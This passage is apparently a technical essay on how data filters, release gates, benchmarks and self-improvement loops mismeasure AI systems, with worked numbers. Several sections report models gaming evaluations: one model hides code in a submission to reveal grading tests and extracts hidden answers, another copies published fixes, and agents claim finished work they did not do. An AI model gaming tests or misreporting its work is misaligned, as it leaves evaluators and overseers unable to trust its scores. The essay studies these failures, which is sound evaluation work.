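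Errors in the classifier's training labels also affect how well a filter works. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies filters that remove particular knowledge from training data. Randomly flipping labels made the filters substantially worse, but even poor classifiers could serve as good filters. Classifiers that labeled individual tokens still worked well when trained on low-quality labels, while those that labeled whole documents did not.

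### Agents that choose the data

People designed all the filters described so far. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, handed that job to coding agents. In their test, Curation-Bench, an agent must select 10,000 of 665,000 training examples, which are mostly images with questions and answers. The agent writes a selection script, and a fixed program trains an image-and-text model on the selected examples and returns its average score on eight benchmarks. The agent then revises the script, for ten rounds in all.

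The model scored 28.8 before this training and 37.1 after training on all 665,000 examples. Random selections of 10,000 averaged 31.9, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Among the agents, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 33.7 over its sessions, OpenAI's Codex 33.3, Qwen3.5 33.2 and Kimi K2.5 32.8. Two published selection methods designed by people scored 33.3 and 33.2. Each agent's figure comes from the best of ten rounds, which inflates it, so the fairer comparison is with the best of ten random selections, which scored 32.5. Claude Code beat that by 1.2 points.

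The agents' reasons were weaker than their results. Kang and colleagues had a language model label each round. In Claude Code's sessions, 57% of rounds rested on concrete evidence, 47% were shallow adjustments, and 27% tried a new type of strategy. The labels are rough, since they came from the same model that was running the agent. In one session, the agent mostly changed how many examples it took from each source, such as COCO, GQA and TextVQA:

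| Round | Selection | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Random | 32.38 | Keep |
| 1 | Balanced sources, more images containing text, no text-only examples | 33.06 | Keep |
| 2 | Balanced sources, longest answers | 32.88 | Discard |
| 3 | Balanced sources, 500 text-only examples | 32.06 | Discard |
| 4 | 2,000 from each image source | 33.23 | Keep |
| 5 | Less COCO and fewer images containing text | 32.56 | Discard |
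| 6 | 2,500 from COCO, 1,875 from each other source | 33.63 | Keep |
| 7 | 3,000 from COCO, 1,750 from each other source | 32.95 | Discard |
| 8 | 2,000 from COCO, more images containing text | 33.70 | Keep |
| 9 | 1,500 from COCO | 33.02 | Discard |
| 10 | More from GQA and TextVQA | 33.74 | Keep |

The changes that the agent kept in rounds 4, 8 and 10 raised its best score by 0.17, 0.07 and 0.04 points. If the scores of random selections have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 0.4, so gains this small could easily be chance. Kang and colleagues did not run this comparison, which is calculated from the published figures. Its main limit is that the 0.3 describes random draws from the whole pool, and repeated runs of one fixed strategy might vary more or less. The comparison also doesn't cast doubt on the session's total gain of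 1.36 points.

The average also hid a loss on one benchmark. In round 10, the score on MMMU, which consists of university-level questions, fell from 34.1 to 30.0. The agent kept the change because gains on other benchmarks slightly outweighed the loss.

Two other sessions suggest that chance can move the score much further. Codex repeated a strategy with a new random seed, the number that determines which examples a random draw selects, and the score fell from 33.27 to 32.40. Claude Code did the same, and its score fell from 33.12 to 32.32. Some drop was likely because the agents had kept the first results for their high scores. Claude Code noted that the seed mattered but proposed testing whether "higher seeds produce better draws", although the size of a seed doesn't affect the quality of a draw. It kept 33.12 as the score to beat and later accepted a change that reached 33.32.

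Claude Code did this under instructions to cite evidence and state a hypothesis before every change. 91% of its rounds counted as grounded in evidence, but its average result fell to 32.9. It did better when required to adapt a published method each time, averaging 34.0, with individual sessions scoring from 32.6 to 34.9. A written reason doesn't make a small difference in scores more reliable. An agent could find out whether the difference is real by training on several draws from each strategy, though it would then try fewer strategies.

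### Why rejected documents hide a filter's errors

A team is less likely to notice a good document that the filter rejected than a bad one that it accepted, because the rejected document doesn't appear in anything the team looks at later. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives the example of a program that picks sentences from company reports for people to label. If the program excludes a relevant sentence, no labeller sees it, so it never enters the labelled data. If a team trained its next filter on those labels, that filter would also miss the kinds of sentence the program had excluded.

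*DEMUN* (2026) describes a search for sheet music in 4 million scanned pages. A first filter passed about 100,000 pages, of which about 1,500 contained music. The researchers could count the false alarms by checking those 100,000 pages, but to count the missed pages they would have had to check all 4 million. Instead, they retrained the filter with a different random seed and counted how many of the known music pages the new version missed. This comparison can reveal mistakes that vary between versions, but not pages that both versions miss, perhaps because of the same unusual notation.

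A filter that rejects nearly everything can discard many good documents even if it rarely makes mistakes. *Recycling the Web* describes developers discarding 99% of web data. If one rejected document in 100 were as good as the documents kept, the discarded data would contain about as many good documents as the filtered dataset.

Rejected documents can also contain useful text. *FLUX* (2026) compared a pipeline that rejects whole documents with one that applies some of the same rules line by line, so that a page with one offensive line loses only that line. The second pipeline kept 16.4% more tokens, and models trained on its output scored 45.45 on average, compared with 44.24 for the first. The first pipeline had therefore been discarding useful material.

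### Sampling the rejects

*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on building an Arabic language model, says that filtering may discard "a small portion of useful text" but that the net effect is strongly positive. That may be right, but finding out whether the portion is small requires checking the rejected documents, and a random sample is often enough. For the filter that was 95% accurate but wrong about 84% of its deletions, a person who read 50 deleted documents would have found about 42 good ones.

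*RARE* (2026) reports an audit of this kind for a language model that removed unsuitable items from a benchmark in two stages. For each stage, researchers judged 120 items the model had rejected and 120 it had passed. They found nothing wrong with 51 of the rejected items from the first stage and 59 from the second. Of the passed items, 8 from the first stage and 12 from the second were faulty. The benchmark's developers accept this imbalance because a flawed question would do more harm than losing a good one.

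The audit also found that the first stage caught 89.6% of the faulty items in a sample where half of the items were rejects. If the stage rejected only 10% of all items, the same error rates among rejected and accepted items would mean that it caught about 49% of the faulty ones. An auditor therefore has to weight the results by the share of items the filter actually rejects.

Weighting also matters when some rejects are more doubtful than others. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review of climate research, used a language model to screen papers for relevance. The researchers ran the model again on 2,497 papers that it had rejected with medium or high confidence, and recovered 25. They then audited a random sample of 150 from the 2,343 papers that the model had now rejected twice, and added 12 more. The second run had not corrected mistakes that the model made consistently.

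Twelve papers out of 150 is 8%, which would suggest about 187 missed papers in all. But the researchers had deliberately sampled more heavily from the medium-confidence rejections, so each group needs its own estimate:

missed items = sum over the groups of (items in the group × share of good items in its sample)

Suppose, for illustration, that 3 of the 90 papers sampled from 2,000 high-confidence rejections were good, as were 9 of the 60 sampled from 343 medium-confidence rejections. The estimate would be 67 plus 51, or about 118 missed papers.

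Small audits can be falsely reassuring. *One note in three* (2026) examines software that writes up medical consultations. A panel of language models reviewed each suspected omission from a note, and an audit then checked the suspicions the panel had dismissed. The audit found no omissions dismissed because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note in a pilot of 15 dismissals, but it found them in 25% of a later sample of 40. If the true share is 25%, a pilot of 15 would find none only about 1% of the time, so the pilot was either very unlucky or drew on different cases. The auditor was a language model that had also sat on the panel, so it was sometimes reviewing its own verdict.

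Reading rejected documents is a useful check only if a person can recognise a useful document, and nobody is sure which documents help a model learn. A team can instead admit a small random share of the rejects to the training data. GPT-3's developers used a random rule that favoured high scores but gave low-scoring documents some chance of getting in. To use this kind of rule as a check, the team has to mark the admitted documents and record the chance each had of being admitted. If the team admits 1% of rejects at random, each admitted document represents 100 rejects.

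The team can then train two small models on equal amounts of text, one on accepted documents only and the other with random rejects in place of some of them. If the second model does just as well, rejecting those documents has brought no measurable benefit. The team would need several runs of each model, because a new random seed alone lowered the score by 0.8 points or more in two Curation-Bench sessions. It would also need tests other than the benchmarks it used to tune the filter, and it would have to repeat the comparison as its models grow, since larger models can learn from text that smaller ones can't use.

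## Approving a model or software release by its test scores

After a developer trains a model on filtered data, a person or a program must decide whether to release it to customers. Each change to ordinary software requires the same decision, often several times a day, so many teams let an automated pipeline make it. The pipeline relies on several measurements, any of which can be wrong.

### What each stage of a release can detect

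Suppose a company wants to replace version 7 of its customer-service assistant with version 8. Its release pipeline builds version 8 by packaging the code, model and settings together, then tests it on prepared questions and compares the results with those of version 7. If version 8 does well enough, the pipeline gives it to a small share of customers, such as 1%, while version 7 serves the rest. Engineers call this a canary release. If errors, speed and other live measurements stay within set limits, the pipeline gives version 8 to more customers in steps. Otherwise it rolls back to version 7.

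| Stage | Can detect | Can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Code that doesn't compile, missing files | A package that runs but does the wrong thing |
| Test | Faults that the prepared questions trigger | Faults that no question triggers, and errors in the answer key |
| Compare | A clear drop in something the team measures | Faults that both versions share, and drops too small to distinguish from chance |
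| Canary | Crashes, slow replies and common errors in real use | Rare faults, delayed harm, and anything the team doesn't measure |
| Promote or roll back | Problems that appear only under heavier use | Harm that restoring version 7 doesn't undo, such as deleted records |

A canary without failures, like any other clean run, proves little about rare faults.

A test can also examine the wrong package. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes whether the checker ran on the intended package from whether its verdict is right. Recording the package and checker versions with each verdict helps to establish the first. Jarmak also warns that a release may go ahead despite a reviewer's recorded rejection, because nothing connects the review to the deployment step. A pipeline cannot rely on an agent's claim to have finished, either. In a collection of 1,750 runs that Jarmak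 describes, one model submitted work in all of its trials, but an external check found that it had solved only 44%.

The comparison stage has to distinguish a real decline from chance. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, built a gate for SharpInsight, their team's business-analysis agent, and tested it on past records from 1,136 users. They split the users at random into two halves 4,000 times and had the gate compare the halves. The halves differed only by chance, so every alarm was false. A simple statistical test that treated each exchange as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, partly because a few heavy users could shift a rate. After Ren and Ahn grouped exchanges by user and recalibrated the thresholds, false alarms occurred in 4.5% of the splits.

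They then planted defects, such as blank answers, in the records of one half. SharpInsight normally failed on 3.6% of exchanges, and the gate had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 3.2 percentage points. Failures would therefore have to almost double before the gate reliably detected the change. The rate at which users had to repeat a request would have to rise by 18.1 points for the same chance of detection. Each half had about 568 users. A canary release to 5% of all the users would reach only 57, so the gate would be even less sensitive. Small declines can also add up because each accepted version becomes the baseline for the next, so three releases that each raised the failure rate by one point might all pass.

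Some live measurements improve when the product gets worse. SharpInsight's users were more likely to return within seven days after a failure (79.1%) than otherwise (60.4%), apparently because many came back to repeat the request. Once Ren and Ahn excluded those repeats, the figures were 47.5% after a failure and 55.7% otherwise, a difference that could be due to chance. In the agent's normal mode, 38.7% of answers that arrived within five seconds failed, while those that took 10 to 120 seconds almost never did. A canary rule that favored return visits or fast replies could have promoted a worse version.

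Ren and Ahn haven't yet used the gate on a real release. It also doesn't check the quality of the answers, which they measure only on samples. Their first measurements were flawed because, to save money, they showed the evaluating models only the beginning and end of long answers, about 6% of the text of a typical long report. About 90% of the reports appeared free of contradictions in those excerpts, but only one of 20 did when the models received the full text.

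### A validator that contained the same mistake

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024). The update had passed an automatic check. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch, present since February, between two parts of the company's software.

CrowdStrike's sensor, a program that runs on each computer, compares the computer's activity with patterns that the company sends out in separate files. In February, the company added a new type of pattern whose written definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as a pattern accepted any value for the 21st input, because the sensor then didn't need to read it. All the patterns in the 12 automated test cases accepted any value for that input. The first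 patterns that CrowdStrike sent to customers did too, and they worked normally.

On 19 July, the company sent out two more patterns, one of which required a specific value for the 21st input. The Content Validator program passed both on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 inputs. The sensor did not supply the 21st, so when it tried to read that value, it read past the end of the list in memory, and Windows crashed.

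The validator ran on the right file, but it used the same wrong definition as the pattern it was checking, so it couldn't detect the error. The stress test and the earlier deployments were weaker evidence than they seemed, because none of them had used the 21st input.

CrowdStrike did not release these files in stages. Releasing them to a small group first would probably have caught this fault, because the sensor crashed the next time Windows sent it a notification of the relevant type. By 29 July, ten days after the release, about 99% of the sensors were back online. The company's fixes included checking the number of inputs when it builds the sensor, testing every input with a specific value, and running each new pattern through the part of the sensor that had failed. It also introduced staged releases with a waiting period between groups of customers, which gives slower faults time to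 appear.

### Tests that reject correct work and pass incomplete work

CrowdStrike's tests missed a fault in the product, but tests can also be faulty themselves. In SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming tasks that Qiu used to study related test cases, a model must repair a real bug without seeing the tests that will grade the repair. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that many faulty tasks had survived that review.

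OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct repair didn't need. One test tried to import a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description hadn't asked for. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also checked for repairs to two others.

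A gate that requires 85% on this benchmark would reject a model that solved the other 418 tasks and none of the 82 faulty ones, because it would score 83.6%. A model that had memorized the original repairs could pass, because it could reproduce the names that the tests expected. OpenAI checked models from three companies for such memorization, and every one could reproduce either an original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A team comparing two of its models might therefore mistake greater exposure to the answers for greater skill.

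OpenAI chose tasks that a model had often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 tasks. This selection also made the audit likely to find overly strict tests and unlikely to find overly lenient ones, which a model tends to pass and which are more dangerous in a release gate.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Software agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and classified 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers per task, working in parallel, classified 249 as broken (34.1%). Neither figure includes any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag.

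This audit found lenient tests, which checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete repair could pass. The agents identified these tests as the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers did so in 9.4%. If the engineers were right, the agents missed more than half of the faults most likely to get a bad model approved.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound tasks. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. This comparison is calculated from OpenAI's figures, but OpenAI doesn't publish it. It doesn't show how the model passed the broken tasks. Some may have had lenient tests, and a model could also have guessed or remembered what the stricter tests required.

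A model may also pass a coding benchmark by looking up the answers. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports an experiment by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In 63% of the runs that Claude Opus 4.8 passed, it had reportedly found the published fix instead of working one out. Its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor removed the project's history and restricted internet access. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the history.

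Faults of these kinds aren't limited to programming tests. Ahmadi Achachlouei, whose work on banks' model checks appears below, cites other audits of agent benchmarks that found leaked solutions and scoring mistakes. *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (Du, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 systems in which agents build machine-learning models. The developers of all 23 relied mainly on the finished model's performance, and none systematically evaluated the decisions that led to it. That is risky because a bad decision can raise the final score, as when an agent accidentally lets information from the test data into the training data and the model looks better than it is.

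### One test run and three results

Even with sound tasks, a score depends on what the evaluator counts as a success. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

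GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one case it hid code in a preliminary submission to reveal the tests that would grade its work, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
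| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from Anthropic. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range where METR's tasks work reliably, and discarding the runs removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

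The outcome of a release gate based on one of these numbers would depend more on the scoring method than on the model. If a company required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method but would need them under the other two.

The cautious choice also depends on the purpose of the gate. If a customer wants to know whether the model can do honest work, counting cheating as failure is cautious because it gives no credit for work the model didn't do. For a safety gate, the same rule can be lenient, because a model that breaks into the grading system fails the task but demonstrates a skill the gate may exist to detect. All three estimates also depend on how much of the cheating METR noticed.

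METR's staff judged the model themselves instead of applying an automatic rule. Because the measurement was unusable, they relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. They concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art and wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. This approach was reasonable, though part of the evidence, the benchmark scores, came from OpenAI, whose model was under review. OpenAI also had to approve the text before publication. METR says that this changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public against treating the evaluation as robust oversight.

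### Models that help to evaluate themselves

An LLM judge is sometimes a copy of the model it evaluates. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its own model, Claude, carries out. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% by August.

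Claude also helped to produce those figures. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records, including Slack messages. It sorted them into categories, 378 at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude graders assigned the level of automation.

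Separate graders prevent the model that gathered the evidence from also giving the verdict. But copies of one model may share a misunderstanding, such as overestimating how much of a task an agent did when the record consists mostly of the agent's own messages. For example, suppose that each task counts equally, and that the graders recognise 90% of the work that Claude truly leads but wrongly assign 10% of the other work to that level. Correcting for these errors would lower a reported share of 26% to 20%.

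The increase since February is harder to dismiss. If the same graders also rated February's work, they can hardly have been wrongly placing 10% of the other work at that level, because in February they placed less than 1% of all the work there. Mistakes could explain the rise only if the error rate had grown since then, for instance because Claude now writes more of the records. People could test this by checking a random sample from each month.

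Human opinion isn't necessarily more reliable than test scores. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites earlier research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from the kind of survey Anthropic used. A useful check would have people examine what happened in particular tasks instead of giving a general impression.

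A grader from another developer may share fewer errors with the model it grades. Du and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 to check the reasoning of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they say this reduces the circularity without removing it. Ren and Ahn instead compared two Claude models and dropped questions on which the models disagreed too often. One dropped question was whether an answer claimed too much. Claude Opus 5.5 judged that it did in 53 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 15. Comparing models this way can identify unreliable questions, but it misses cases where both models give the same wrong answer.

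Anthropic's index could affect decisions if a company or a government used it to enforce a limit on automated research. It isn't used to approve releases, and a modest error in it wouldn't lead a company to release a faulty model to customers.

### Nine ways to pass without being right

Banks check the statistical models they use to approve loans, and some developers propose giving part of that work to language-model agents. Ahmadi Achachlouei built a set of artificial cases for testing such agents, then found that his own evaluation had repeatedly passed when it shouldn't have. He hasn't tested any language-model agents yet, so his results concern the evaluation itself.

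The cases are six versions of one invented credit-scoring model. Two have no faults, and the other four have five between them. In one version, a wrong weight raises an applicant's score from 536 to 561, past the 550 limit for approval, so an applicant who should be rejected is approved. In another, the score is wrong at one boundary value, but the applicant is rejected either way, so a test that compared only the decisions would miss the error. In a third, the developer wrote that the model's predictions are acceptable, although one group of borrowers had 45 defaults where the model predicted 20. Fixed tests, which use no language model, report three of the five faults.

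Ahmadi Achachlouei then wrote five simple programs to stand in for agents with known habits. One gives the ideal answer to every case. The others have these results:

| Scripted behaviour | Cases judged correctly | Faults found | Faults found beyond the fixed tests | Problem that the first two scores hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat what the fixed tests report | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Adds no detection |
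| Also ask for further review every time | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Also report harmless differences as faults | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 9 false alarms on 14 harmless differences |
| Also accept the developer's statements | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Endorses all 3 false statements |

The usual scores don't distinguish the four programs, although a bank would have different reasons for rejecting each one. All three faults they were credited with finding were already in the fixed tests' report. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added a fixed test for the borrowers' defaults, the score of the program that only repeats results rose to 5 of 6 cases and 4 of 5 faults, though its code hadn't changed. A team looking only at the score would have thought the agent had improved.

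The same person wrote both the programs and the rules for scoring them, so the experiment can't show how often real agents behave in these ways. It does show that the usual scores can be the same for a useless helper and a harmful one. He proposes crediting an agent only for detecting faults that the fixed tests miss, and penalizing it for false alarms and unnecessary work.

The evaluation went through several versions, each with automatic checks of its own. Three of those versions passed every check while containing the following faults:

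| Version | Checks passed | Faults that the checks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 of 15 | The instructions or records hinted at the answer |
| | | A response in the right format counted as correct, whatever its text said |
| | | The deployed credit model reused the reference model's code, so a mistake could appear in both |
| 0.4 | 41 of 41 | The agent got credit for faults that the fixed tests had already reported |
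| | | False alarms and unnecessary actions cost nothing |
| | | The test inputs left out some boundary and invalid values |
| | | The comparison program never ran the credit model it was supposed to check, so every comparison passed |
| | | The verifying program silently repaired a case file that someone had altered |
| 0.6 | 62 of 62 | Missing or invalid responses dropped out of the error rate |

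Several of these mistakes could happen in any release pipeline. A comparison that never runs the new version will approve every release, and its log will contain only passes. Shared code hides errors for the same reason that a shared definition hid CrowdStrike's. The mistake of dropping missing responses turned 49.2% into 82% in the nightly job. In Ahmadi Achachlouei's example, an agent misses one of two faults because its response is invalid. Its miss rate is 50% if the invalid response is counted and zero if it is excluded.

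Adding checks didn't reliably improve the evaluation. The number of checks had quadrupled by version 0.6, and one of the nine faults still got through. Ahmadi Achachlouei found the faults in AI-assisted reviews, not through the checks. He then reintroduced them in 16 variations to test the current checks. The checks now catch all 16, but three got past until he wrote new checks aimed at them, so the result is weak evidence that the checks would catch faults he hasn't thought of. When he reworded hints about the answer in three ways, each version still passed all 64 current checks.

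### Who has approved releases so far

Programs approve changes to ordinary software. Anthropic's Claude Ship can approve a code change where a customer's policy allows it, and CrowdStrike's validator let a faulty file through to customers' computers. The validator was a conventional program with a wrong assumption, not an agent. The incident is good evidence that a faulty check can do great damage, but not of how a language-model agent would have judged the same file.

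There is much less evidence about agents as release managers. Barnes and colleagues found no delivery system that let an agent change release gates without human approval. They also found no standard benchmark that tests agents on approval gates and records when people override them. They cite a large study of the code that agents contribute to projects on GitHub, but point out that it doesn't cover deployment decisions.

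Anthropic lets software approve individual actions by its agents. Mint reports that an automatic monitor screens every action before it happens, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Another system examines completed work and selects roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those reach a person. The monitor decides whether an agent may take its next step, which is a smaller decision than whether to release a new model to the public. The low share of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely try anything dangerous or that the monitor misses many dangerous actions.

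In the documented cases involving frontier models, the most capable ones available, people use automated scores. OpenAI says that benchmark results inform its deployment and safety decisions, so a defective benchmark could influence a release without deciding it alone. In METR's evaluation, people rejected the scores their own method had produced and relied on other evidence. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review had become the constraint on Anthropic's development by mid-2026, so people were still reviewing at least some of the code.

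None of these cases shows a software agent approving the release of a frontier model. The closest direct evidence comes from Anthropic's index, whose highest level requires an AI system to develop, test and deploy a solution with no human involvement. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude reached that level in none of the work the company measured. But this evidence covers only one company and depends on ratings by Claude. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies, so outsiders might not know if a developer had begun to let an agent approve releases.

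## Repeated selection on one score, and deliberate manipulation of it

A release gate usually tests one candidate at a time. But developers, and now agents, also produce many versions of a prompt, program or model, score them all and keep the best. The winner's score is then usually too high through chance alone, even if the metric is right on average. It can also be too high because the optimising program exploited a fault in the evaluator, or because somebody outside the team tailored their work to manipulate the score.

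### Why the best score is usually too high

Treat each score as the sum of an item's true value and an error, and measure both from the group's average, so that each has a mean of zero. If both are normally distributed and the error doesn't depend on the true value, then

expected true value = r × score

r = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

So r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences. On average, an item with a high score is both good and lucky, so its true value lies closer to the group's average than its score does.

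Suppose a team tests 100 versions of a prompt. Their accuracy averages 70%, their scores have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and r is 0.5. The highest of 100 normally distributed scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 80%. Its expected true accuracy is half as far above the mean, at 75%. If a gate requires 78%, the winner will pass even though its true accuracy is probably below 78%.

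Picking the winner was still sensible, because 75% is better than the 70% that a random choice would give, though the truly best version would average about 77%. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, likewise separates overstating the winner's value from failing to choose the best option. A team can choose the best version and still overstate its value, because that version may also have been lucky.

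The overstatement grows with the number of candidates. With 1,000 versions, the winner would score about 83% but have an expected true accuracy of 76.5%. A longer test reduces the overstatement. Four times as many questions would cut the error variance to a quarter and raise r to 0.8, so the best of 100 versions would score about 78% and have an expected true accuracy of 76%.

Public leaderboards select in the same way. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much this inflates the winning score. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of a benchmark's tasks and ranked the models on it. They then compared each winner's score on the sample with its score on the whole benchmark, and scaled the average difference to the benchmark's full size. On SWE-bench Verified, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%, which the method lowers to 78.3%. Across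 14 benchmarks the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and it was largest for a benchmark with 50 tasks. As a check, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The winners' scores were off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it.

The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. These small gains are only a rough sign of luck, because the previous record was inflated too. The resampled rankings are better evidence, because each of the two leaders came first in about 30% of them and the third-placed model in 26%, so the benchmark can't show which of the three is best. The correction accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for the faulty tests and memorised repairs that OpenAI found in the same benchmark.

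Ordinary confidence intervals are also wrong for an item selected for having the top score, because they are calculated as if it had not been selected that way. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) provides intervals that account for the selection and adapt to how much bias it caused.

### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Some systems select repeatedly, keeping each change that raises the score, as the Curation-Bench agents did with their data-selection scripts. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies how far the score in such a loop departs from the system's true performance.

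Accepting only apparent improvements adds to the bias when most changes do harm. Suppose each change lowers accuracy by 2 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points. About 16% of the changes will look like improvements, with an average measured gain of about 1 point. Over 20 rounds, each with new questions, an agent would accept about three changes and report a total gain of about 3 points, while its true accuracy fell by about 6.

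Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, four versions per round, and keep the best if it beat the current one. They also scored versions on 600 questions that the loop never used. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the setting. With 16 test questions, the winner's true advantage over the average rewrite in its round was 1% to 51% of the measured advantage, so r, as used above, was sometimes close to zero.

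In runs that Hu and Tang planned in advance, loops that selected on 16 questions ended with scores 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on the 600 unused questions. When loops selected on 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On one task, sorting bank customers' requests, the score on the 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy didn't improve.

The same happened with GEPA, a published program that evolves prompts and returns the version with the best validation score. With 16 validation questions, it gave these results:

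| Task | Gain on the 16 questions, in points | Gain on the 600 unused questions, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying general questions (TREC) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Sorting bank customers' requests (Banking77) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

The table shows what an agent would believe if it read only the optimiser's log. It doesn't cast doubt on the gains published by GEPA's developers, who report accuracy on separate test sets.

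Hu and Tang tested three stricter rules for accepting changes: a significance test, a rule based on earlier pilot runs, and a rule that made each winner confirm its gain on a second half of the questions. Over whole runs, none beat simply keeping any change that scored better, and the significance test lost most of the available gain on TREC. One possible reason is an effect they call lock-in. Once the loop accepts a version with a luckily high score, later versions have to beat that inflated score, so the loop rejects many changes even without a stricter rule. Their data fit this explanation, but they didn't isolate the cause.

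Using more questions made the reported score more accurate, but improved the result less reliably. Increasing the number from 16 to 256 raised the smaller model's true gain on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but made no detectable difference on the maths problems. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the average bias, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

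### Self-tuning that lost the rare cases

Even a large test set contains few examples of a rare condition, so a selection that depends on those examples is noisy. Cagan, Fard and colleagues observed this at Massachusetts General Hospital (*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, 2026). Their system, Pythia, uses the language model Llama 3.1 70B to decide whether a doctor's note mentions a symptom.

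Pythia started from a prompt that contained only the symptom's name and revised it over seven rounds. In each round it classified 200 notes that clinicians had already labelled and calculated its sensitivity and specificity. Some agents then explained the missed cases or the false alarms, and other agents used the explanations to write a new prompt. Cagan and colleagues tested the prompts on another 200 notes. They report F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with the share of positive verdicts that are correct.

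| Symptom | Share of notes with it | F1 in round 1 | F1 in round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog after Covid | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 |

For brain fog, sensitivity on the second set of notes swung between 100% and zero. Only about six of the 200 notes mentioned brain fog, so each one moved the sensitivity by about 17 points. Because cases were so rare, the system was still 95% to 97% accurate in rounds 3 and 6, when it found none of them.

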